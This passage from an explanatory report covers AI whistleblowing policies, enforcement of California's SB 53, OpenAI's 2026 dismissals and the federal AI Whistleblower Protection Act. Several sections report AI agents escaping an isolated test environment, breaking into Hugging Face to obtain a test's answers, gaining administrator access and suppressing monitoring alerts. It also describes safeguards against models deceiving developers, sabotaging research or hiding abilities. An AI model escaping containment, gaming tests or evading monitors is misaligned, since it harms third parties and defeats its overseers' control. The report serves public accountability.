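The duty to follow a published framework also gives companies a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic already had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling dangerous capabilities, but just before SB 53 took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher found the new document much thinner. It listed levels of risk but made no binding commitment to act when a model reached them. Anthropic can therefore publish on time and follow its legal framework while changing its more demanding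 policy as it likes. In February 2026 it dropped the Responsible Scaling Policy's central promise, to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

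## Do staff at AI companies have better ways to raise concerns than in 2024?

At OpenAI, at least, written policy gives staff better ways to raise concerns than they had in 2024. Since January 2026, anyone who works there can ask for a review of a safety concern even if nobody has broken a rule, and can go to the government without telling the company first. Anthropic has also published a policy, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not by late January 2026. It is much less clear whether staff can use these rules safely. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and an executive who had objected to a product, and all four disputed the company's reasons.

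### OpenAI's hotline and first published policy

OpenAI (2026) says its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, started in April 2024. It had earlier told senators that the hotline started in March, but either month is before Vox's first story. Both dates come from the company alone, though Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) shows that OpenAI was already pointing to an "integrity hotline" on June 4.

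The reporting is more likely to have prompted OpenAI to publish its whistleblower policy. In the summer of 2024 the company told reporters that it had such a policy, but outsiders could not read it. In their U.S. Senate letter, the five senators asked how OpenAI protected its staff from retaliation and who oversaw its reporting channels. That October the company published its three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). No law required this and no other leading AI company had done it, so the news stories and the letters that followed them are the most likely reason.

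The policy did little for the kind of complaint that had reached the press. It covered AI safety concerns only where someone had broken a law or a company policy. OpenAI referred concerns about launches and research plans to the teams responsible for that work. An employee who thought one week was too short to test GPT-4o, but could not point to a broken rule, would probably have been referred back to the people managing the launch.

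### What the 2026 revision changed

OpenAI announced a 13-page revision, its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), on January 12, 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect. The old and new texts compare as follows.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Officers, employees and extended workers | Employees, agents, interns, extended workers and anyone else providing services. Former staff only where EU law requires it. |
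| Which safety concerns count? | Violations of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| Who looks into them? | Unnamed "dedicated functions", or the responsible team if the concern is about a business decision | The Compliance team, with subject experts |
| Does the board hear of them? | Its Audit Committee hears of certain kinds of misconduct | The Audit Committee may hear of serious misconduct, and the Safety and Security Committee of safety concerns |
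| When does the person hear back? | At OpenAI's discretion | Within 2 business days and again within 30 days for misconduct; at the end of the review for safety concerns |
| May staff go to the government? | OpenAI does not prohibit it | Yes, without telling OpenAI first |
| May staff go to the press? | No permission, and leaks are a concern to report | Unauthorised disclosure is misconduct, with narrow exceptions under EU law |

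The broader definition of a safety concern is the largest improvement. OpenAI's examples include gaps in its launch processes, so the employee worried about GPT-4o could now go to Compliance, which could take the matter to a board committee. But OpenAI does not treat this review as a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, and may close the matter if they did. The review could therefore help correct a decision made without enough information, but it would do less about one that well-informed managers had made to meet a deadline.

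The new policy is narrower in one respect. In 2024, any violation of a company safety policy counted as reportable misconduct. The 2026 list of misconduct includes such violations only if they were intentional, so a team that skipped a required test by mistake might face only the lighter review. But SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published safety framework, and breaking the law counts as misconduct whether or not it was intentional. OpenAI also gives failure to comply with that framework as an example of a safety concern, so an employee could reasonably be unsure which process applies.

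OpenAI's rule on going to the government addresses the allegation in the SEC complaint that staff needed the company's consent first. The company now names Congress and California's Attorney General among the bodies that staff may approach. The "Right to Warn" signatories had also wanted anonymous access to the board and to a suitable independent organisation. But Compliance decides which concerns reach the board, and the policy provides no route to an independent organisation.

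OpenAI's 2024 policy forbade staff to try to identify anyone who had used the hotline anonymously. The main text of the new policy omits that ban and instead assures staff that OpenAI cannot access the data that would identify them.

Confidentiality rules have changed least. OpenAI still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and it asks staff to report colleagues who leak to the media. An appendix for the European Union says that EU law may protect people who publicly disclose breaches of it, for example after the company and the authorities have failed to act or when the danger is imminent. This protection comes close to the signatories' most radical request, but it was granted by European legislators, not OpenAI, and does not help the company's staff in San Francisco.

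### Why OpenAI revised the policy

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in 2024 to support people who raise concerns at AI companies, had assessed the first policy and sent OpenAI its criticisms. Its main objection was to the role of the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says OpenAI has at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and calls the expanded policy the most comprehensive of its kind at any leading AI company.

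AIWI's influence is hard to measure, because OpenAI told the group that it was already revising the policy when the criticisms arrived. SB 53 is the clearer cause, since the new policy cites the law and directs staff to the Attorney General's hotline. But SB 53 requires a much narrower channel, so it does not explain why OpenAI opened its own channel to everyone or why that channel covers less serious harms.

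OpenAI's policy also leaves out some things that SB 53 does require. AIWI found no commitment to send monthly updates to the person who made a report, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or an annual notice telling staff of their rights. It also found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee who wants to report an executive cannot learn from the policy who would handle the report.

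It is also uncertain whether an employee could enforce the policy's promises in court. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI warned that such contracts usually override internal promises, so staff can rely only on statutory protection.

### Have other companies published their policies?

On July 30, 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, supported by the Whistleblowing International Network and some of its members (WIN, 2025). At that point, only OpenAI had done so. AIWI wanted Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral to follow (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025). It also asked for evidence that the policies worked.

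Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy around the end of 2025. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, was pleased that the company had apparently acted without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The campaign may have helped, but SB 53, signed in September, would soon require Anthropic to have a reporting channel anyway.

Anthropic's published policy covers reports of failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the usefulness of the reporting policy depends on what Anthropic commits to in that document. Failing to pause development would have been one of the most important breaches an employee could report, but it stopped being a breach in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

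The campaign had less success elsewhere. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy. One AI company, which Koch would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

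A company may have a good policy without publishing it, but outsiders and people considering a job offer then cannot compare it with other companies' policies.

### The dismissals of 2026

In early January 2026, around the time of the revision, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes her calling the allegation "absolutely false". Both articles retell a Wall Street Journal story, so they do not corroborate each other.

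The order of events is consistent with both retaliation and an ordinary personnel case involving someone who happened to disagree about a product. Nobody has published the evidence behind the accusation, and it is not known whether she used a formal channel. Her objection would probably have counted as a safety concern under the revised policy. SB 53 would have helped her little, because sexual content in a chatbot is far from a catastrophic risk.

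On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI accused the fired safety researchers of a "pattern of misconduct" in handling research information, which it said went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The company did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

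The three gave different accounts of their cases:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR" was his job, he wrote, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
- Wang said the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had granted her access for recruiting, had not acted on her request to remove it, and heard from her within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.
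- Balesni had been working with outsiders on how to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers' joint letter describes him as checking with his managers and removing sensitive details before he shared anything.

Wang's account is the easiest to test, since her request to the IT department and her message to the executive should have left records. OpenAI has not published those records, and no outside body is known to have examined either side's account. The timing looks suspicious because all three had posted about AI safety in the weeks before they lost their jobs. But 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for managing the speed of AI development, so support for slowing down cannot by itself explain why these three lost theirs.

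The dispute exposes a gap in the written rules. OpenAI's policy protects reports to outside "authorities", meaning government bodies, and METR is not one. It also treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so someone whose job is to brief an outside evaluator must know exactly what managers have authorised. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation. SB 53 would not have protected reports to a private evaluator either.

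In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's safety oversight bodies that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". The three have an obvious interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissal. Employees who don't know what conduct led to a dismissal will tend to avoid anything that might have. They also have a lot to lose, because OpenAI's promise of May 2024 protects only vested equity, and dismissed employees can still lose the rest.

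### Were the critics who left free to speak?

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that the company's culture was "broken" and that its habit of releasing products and fixing problems later "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

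Robinson's case is better evidence that staff can speak freely than that of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic that September before any of his equity there had vested. Robinson had been at OpenAI so long that he probably had vested equity, and under the exit agreement of early 2024 he could have lost all of it for publishing such an essay. Coxon also had less to disclose. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but worried about what competition would lead it to do.

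Neither man is known to have signed a non-disparagement agreement, and their public criticism suggests that they had not, or did not expect their former employer to enforce one. OpenAI's ban on revealing trade secrets applies to former employees, so Robinson was free to condemn the company's culture but not to publish any internal documents he had seen. It is not known what Coxon signed at Anthropic. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote in 2024 that the company would keep honouring mutual non-disparagement agreements, but Coxon was a researcher there for only four months, so he is unlikely to have had one.

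Whether staff can speak out and keep their jobs is a harder test. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's warning. In June 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. The two Anthropic employees took a risk that those four avoided, though two people at a different company are not enough to show a trend.

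### Do the internal channels work?

OpenAI has published no figures on how many people use the Integrity Line, what they report or what happens to them afterwards. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked for some of these numbers in August 2024. AIWI wants every company to publish such statistics, and noted that OpenAI's revised policy did not provide for this. The public cases may give too bleak a picture, because dismissals and resignations become news but a concern that Compliance resolved quietly would not.

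AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It cites research finding that more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. But most workers probably tell their employer first, so the figure doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier. A better reason for the advice is the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who reports a securities violation only to the Integrity Line does not have that protection.

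## Has SB 53 been enforced when violations were reported?

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California had not publicly enforced it against anyone. In February and again in September, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed xAI's missed deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Fortune reported both claims, but Rob Bonta, the state's Attorney General, announced no action on either. In November he did sue OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's own AI agents had carried out and OpenAI itself had disclosed, but he used older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

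Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53's transparency rules, so a watchdog or a journalist who finds a violation has to persuade his office to act.

### The claim about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which safeguards apply at each level of risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had skipped one of these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The group read the framework as requiring special protection against misalignment at this level, in case the model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, so skipping the safeguard would have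 broken the law.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had not found that ability in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

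The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the rule did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

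One good point in OpenAI's favour is that it labelled the model High as a precaution, writing in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. If the state fined a company over a cautious label, other companies would have a reason to label their models less strictly. But SB 53 lets companies write their own rules, and it seems fair to hold them to the natural reading of what they wrote. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little.

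The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public step followed. In July, after the attack by OpenAI's agents, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were asking whether OpenAI had properly applied its misalignment safeguards to models it used widely inside the company. The attack made the February complaint look more important, but it involved other models and does not show who was right about the wording.

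### The claim about missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September complaint was simpler, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework committed OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and assigning each risk a tier from one to three, with different precautions at each tier. Forlini (2026) reported on September 14, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

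OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework instead. The two documents differ as follows.

| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, according to OpenAI | To explain how its safety practices fit regulatory requirements | To manage the most serious risks from advanced AI |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks, biological risks and AI self-improvement, among others. Not loss of control, according to the Midas Project. |
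| Grades | Tiers one to three | Levels that include High and Critical |
| Published for GPT-6 Astra | No tiers | Critical, for cyberattacks |

OpenAI again told Fortune that it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach but did not explain why it had published no tiers under the other document.

This claim is stronger than the one in February, because anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier. It does not establish whether OpenAI assigned tiers without publishing them. If it did, it may have followed its framework, but it would also have to show that its release reports summarised its assessments of catastrophic risk, which SB 53 separately requires. The law counts a model evading its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk, so a report that did not assess this would be hard to defend. If OpenAI never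 assigned the tiers, it did not do what it had promised.

Even the maximum fine would be small for OpenAI. At $1 million per violation, the three releases could cost it $3 million, or $12 million if a court counted each missing tier separately. A ruling that the company must follow its framework as written would matter more, because every other large developer would have to take it into account.

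No official has publicly acted on this complaint. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, sixteen days after the Fortune story, but the subpoena was part of Bonta's already announced investigation into the cyberattack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

The Carnegie Endowment's November report indicates that California has not settled how detailed a framework must be. Until it does, complaints of this kind are harder to resolve because a company can respond by disputing what its own words meant, as OpenAI did in February.

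### Why the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which describes the state's later complaint. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had gained access to five customer datasets.

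California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's definitions, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the threshold for a catastrophic risk is far higher. The closest fit is a category for models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. It excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Access to five datasets falls far short of the other thresholds, and the state's conclusion implies that the attack did not fall into the deception category either.

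Even if the law had covered the attack, OpenAI would have reported it to the state confidentially, so the public would still have depended on OpenAI or Hugging Face to disclose it.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower SB 53. Comparing the bills partly supports him. Under SB 1047, reportable incidents could include a model acting in a way that no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the attack did not raise that risk, but it could not have relied on the absence of injuries. Wiener also bears some responsibility for the gap, since he agreed to the September 2025 amendments that narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident.

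### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

A month after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

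This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents reached customer data. It would not have covered an attack on OpenAI's own systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that bypass a developer's internal controls. The state later alleged that such an attack had happened and that experimental agents had obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

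OpenAI very probably changed its position because of the attack. The company also had less to lose from a stricter law than before, because it was already tightening its own safeguards and a legal duty would apply equally to competitors. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement.

No amendment appears to have passed. OpenAI published its request on August 21, and the legislature's deadline to pass bills for the year was August 31. That left very little time to change a law that Wiener had spent most of 2025 negotiating.

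### From letters to a subpoena

Members of Congress were the first to ask questions. Representative Greg Casar sent letters in response to an attack that OpenAI had already made public, but the letters did not get him the logs he wanted.

Unlike Casar, Bonta could compel an answer, because courts can enforce investigative subpoenas. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did acknowledge to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported.

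OpenAI says most of the incidents it has identified were minor. If so, the difference between the two figures is less alarming than it looks. Outsiders would need a description of the other incidents to judge, and the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all of them.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, the company's commercial arm, and the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes these main accusations:

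- Safeguards. OpenAI deliberately removed or left out protections when it experimented with models it knew to be dangerous, and ran them in a test environment with exploitable flaws.
- Monitoring. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. By its own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
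- Misleading statements. OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies.
- Other attacks. The agents also got into systems outside Hugging Face, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.
- Obstruction. OpenAI thwarted the state's attempts to find out what had gone wrong.

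At a press conference, Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys and said that nobody should build or test things that can hurt people "without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He wrote that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

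Pusateri is right that the problem is not confined to OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarises reports by the BBC and the Guardian. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to Johnson's CyberScoop article *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI's precautions may therefore have been normal for the industry. That would help it answer the charge that it was unusually careless, but not so much the charge that it misled people, which depends on what it told them.

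No court is known to have ruled on any of this. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI over the attack under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls that case completely without merit.

### Is SB 53 part of the suit?

The two laws in the complaint's title are California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisances. A public nuisance interferes with rights a community shares, as when a factory pollutes a town's water. The state does not mention SB 53 in the complaint's title or introduction, and news reports of the filing do not describe a claim under it.

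The state could still argue in this case that OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to follow its published framework, because a business practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The state accuses the company of ignoring its internal policies, which is close to that argument, but SB 53 does not make every internal policy binding.

The older laws probably suited Bonta better. Under SB 53, he would have had to link OpenAI's conduct to its framework or to catastrophic risk, but the Unfair Competition Law lets him challenge any misleading statement about how safely the company tests its models. SB 53's main sanction is a fine, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations.

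He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, less than the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a separate violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

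### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the dangers their technology may pose to consumers' digital security, Bot Mutiny reports, citing the Guardian. The agency confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

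The FTC cannot enforce SB 53, a state law, so it is relying on the general consumer protection power it already had in 2024.

The FTC began its inquiry in the summer of 2026, before the Midas Project's September complaint. The agency's interest in safety incidents suggests that the July disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta prompted the inquiry. This is only an inference from the subject and timing, and it would be wrong if the inquiry began in June.

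### Did journalists or watchdogs set officials moving?

There is little reason to credit reporters with Bonta's suit, since Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI announced it. By early September, Bonta had opened an investigation and said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which retells a Politico story. He listed consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights among the areas of law he was watching, but not SB 53.

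In their complaint, the state's lawyers criticise "public reporting" and OpenAI's own statements for evoking "science fiction fantasies" about an attack that they say had an ordinary cause. Boone reported that the lawyers draw their evidence from OpenAI's publications, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and the finding, in a research report a month later, that more capable models are harder to supervise.

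The complaint also quotes a public warning from current and former OpenAI employees of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quotation is useful to the state, but the case does not depend on it.

Bonta's office had already spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans to restructure, and in October 2025 it obtained concessions that included a promise to prioritise safety, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The binding agreement also required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, Shopifreaks reports. This experience may help explain why Bonta could act within weeks of the attack.

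Reporters may still have made the incident harder for officials to ignore, and they helped bring later incidents to light. But the Midas Project's complaints are a useful comparison, because Fortune covered them prominently and they concerned duties that SB 53 clearly imposes. They described missing safeguards and paperwork, with no victim, whereas the July attack had a victim and OpenAI had admitted it.

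The lawsuit could also make companies less willing to disclose such attacks. OpenAI announced the July attack although SB 53 did not require it to, and four months later the state used OpenAI's disclosures against it. SB 53 still does not require companies to report similar incidents in which nobody is hurt.

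## Has reporting changed federal law or the laws of other states?

By early December 2026, reporting on AI companies had not changed federal law, though it had helped produce a bill. In 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley questioned OpenAI because of stories in The Washington Post. He introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to attach it to the annual defence bill in June 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's SB 53, but California's bills probably influenced them more than any news story did.

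### From Grassley's letter to a bill

Reporting contributed indirectly to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The press release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, attributes the bill to AI companies' "restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements", which discourage staff from going to the government. The release mentions no news story, but the only background it gives is Grassley's 2024 letter to Sam Altman, which relied mainly on two Post stories. A release from the office of the Democratic co-sponsor, Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), gives the same reason for the bill without mentioning the letter.

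Grassley had long objected to restrictive confidentiality agreements, so he might eventually have taken up the cause of AI workers without the press stories. Congress also tended to pass whistleblower laws one industry at a time, a practice that Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces to a 1978 law on nuclear energy. The stories therefore probably explain the timing of Grassley's turn to AI better than they explain any particular clause of the bill.

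Advocates also pushed for the bill, and some had ties to the original stories. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the people who complained to the SEC about OpenAI, also chairs the National Whistleblower Center, which endorsed the bill. The complaint, the Post's story about it and the campaign for the bill are therefore not independent evidence that Congress saw a problem.

Both releases describe the restrictive agreements as a current problem, but neither names a company that was still using them. OpenAI had promised a year earlier to drop its non-disparagement terms. A law could still be useful because confidentiality agreements remained common and a company could bring back harsher terms.

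### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would apply to far more workplaces than SB 53, which covers only frontier developers. It defines both "employer" and "artificial intelligence" so broadly that it could cover a bank that uses an algorithm to approve loans. The main terms are these:

- People. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors.
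- Subject. They may report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They may also report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A reasonable belief is enough.
- Recipients. The report may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem.
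- Retaliation. An employer may not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against someone for a lawful report. This includes the terms that apply after a person has left.
- Procedure. The worker complains to the Secretary of Labor and can go to a federal court, with a jury, if there is no final decision within 180 days.
- Remedies. A worker who wins gets the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs.
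- Contracts. No agreement can waive these rights, including one that requires the worker to go to arbitration first.

The bill's ban on forced arbitration would have affected OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement, which sent disputes to private arbitration. Its protection for former staff, whom SB 53 does not mention, also covers a situation close to the one Vox reported. If OpenAI had cancelled a former employee's vested equity because she had written to a senator, she could probably have sued under the bill.

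The bill would still not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo. OpenAI threatened his equity because he would not sign a promise not to criticise the company, and he had not reported anything to the government. The bill does not protect statements to journalists, so a company could still ask departing staff not to criticise it in public. It also does not protect reports to a private evaluator such as METR, which were the subject of OpenAI's dispute with one of the safety researchers it dismissed in 2026.

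AIWI, the whistleblower support group, backs the bill but wants Congress to protect more people than employees and contractors.

### The same warning under SB 53 and the federal bill

SB 53 uses almost the same phrase, "specific and substantial danger", but requires the danger to come from a catastrophic risk. The difference is clearest in a case like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

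Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had noticed the flaw in the test environment a week earlier. She tells her manager that agents could get out and attack other companies, and he ignores her. She then writes to the government.

SB 53 would probably not protect her warning about the danger. She would be a covered employee only if her job involved safety incidents. Even then, she would need reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe, and the agents' access to five customer datasets would probably not provide it. She would instead have to show that OpenAI was breaking a law, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework.

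Under the federal bill, her job would not matter, and the bill sets no minimum number of casualties. Her manager's inaction would support her claim that the company had failed to respond. She would still have to argue that a break-in at a software company endangered public safety or national security, which a court might doubt if only data was at risk. The clause about security lapses would not help her, because it concerns people stealing AI technology, and here the AI was breaking into someone else's systems.

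In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the same attack to argue for the bill. They point out that the federal standard already protects government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. Koch founded AIWI, so this is an advocate's reading, but the wording supports it. LawAI also considers the protection for warnings about dangers that break no law the most important part of the bill.

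One weakness in the bill's wording is that it protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger. If an employee went straight to Congress without telling anyone at work, the company might object that it never had a chance to respond.

### The amendment to the defence bill

The Senate sent Grassley's bill to its health and labour committee instead of the Judiciary Committee, which he chairs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the health and labour committee's chairman, to support the bill. In July 2026 a bill-tracking page, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it as in committee.

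By then, on June 24, Grassley and Coons had filed an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act with nearly identical whistleblower protections. Congress passes the act every year, and members try to attach unrelated bills that would struggle to get a vote alone. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them.

The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment among more than 230 filed that day, all "ordered to lie on the table". Senators could still take it up later, so the order was not a defeat.

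The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. On July 14 Senate Democrats blocked it in protest at the war with Iran (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*). The vote was 50 to 46 in favour, but the bill needed 60. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the House had passed with the Senate armed services committee's version, which suggests the full Senate had still not passed its own.

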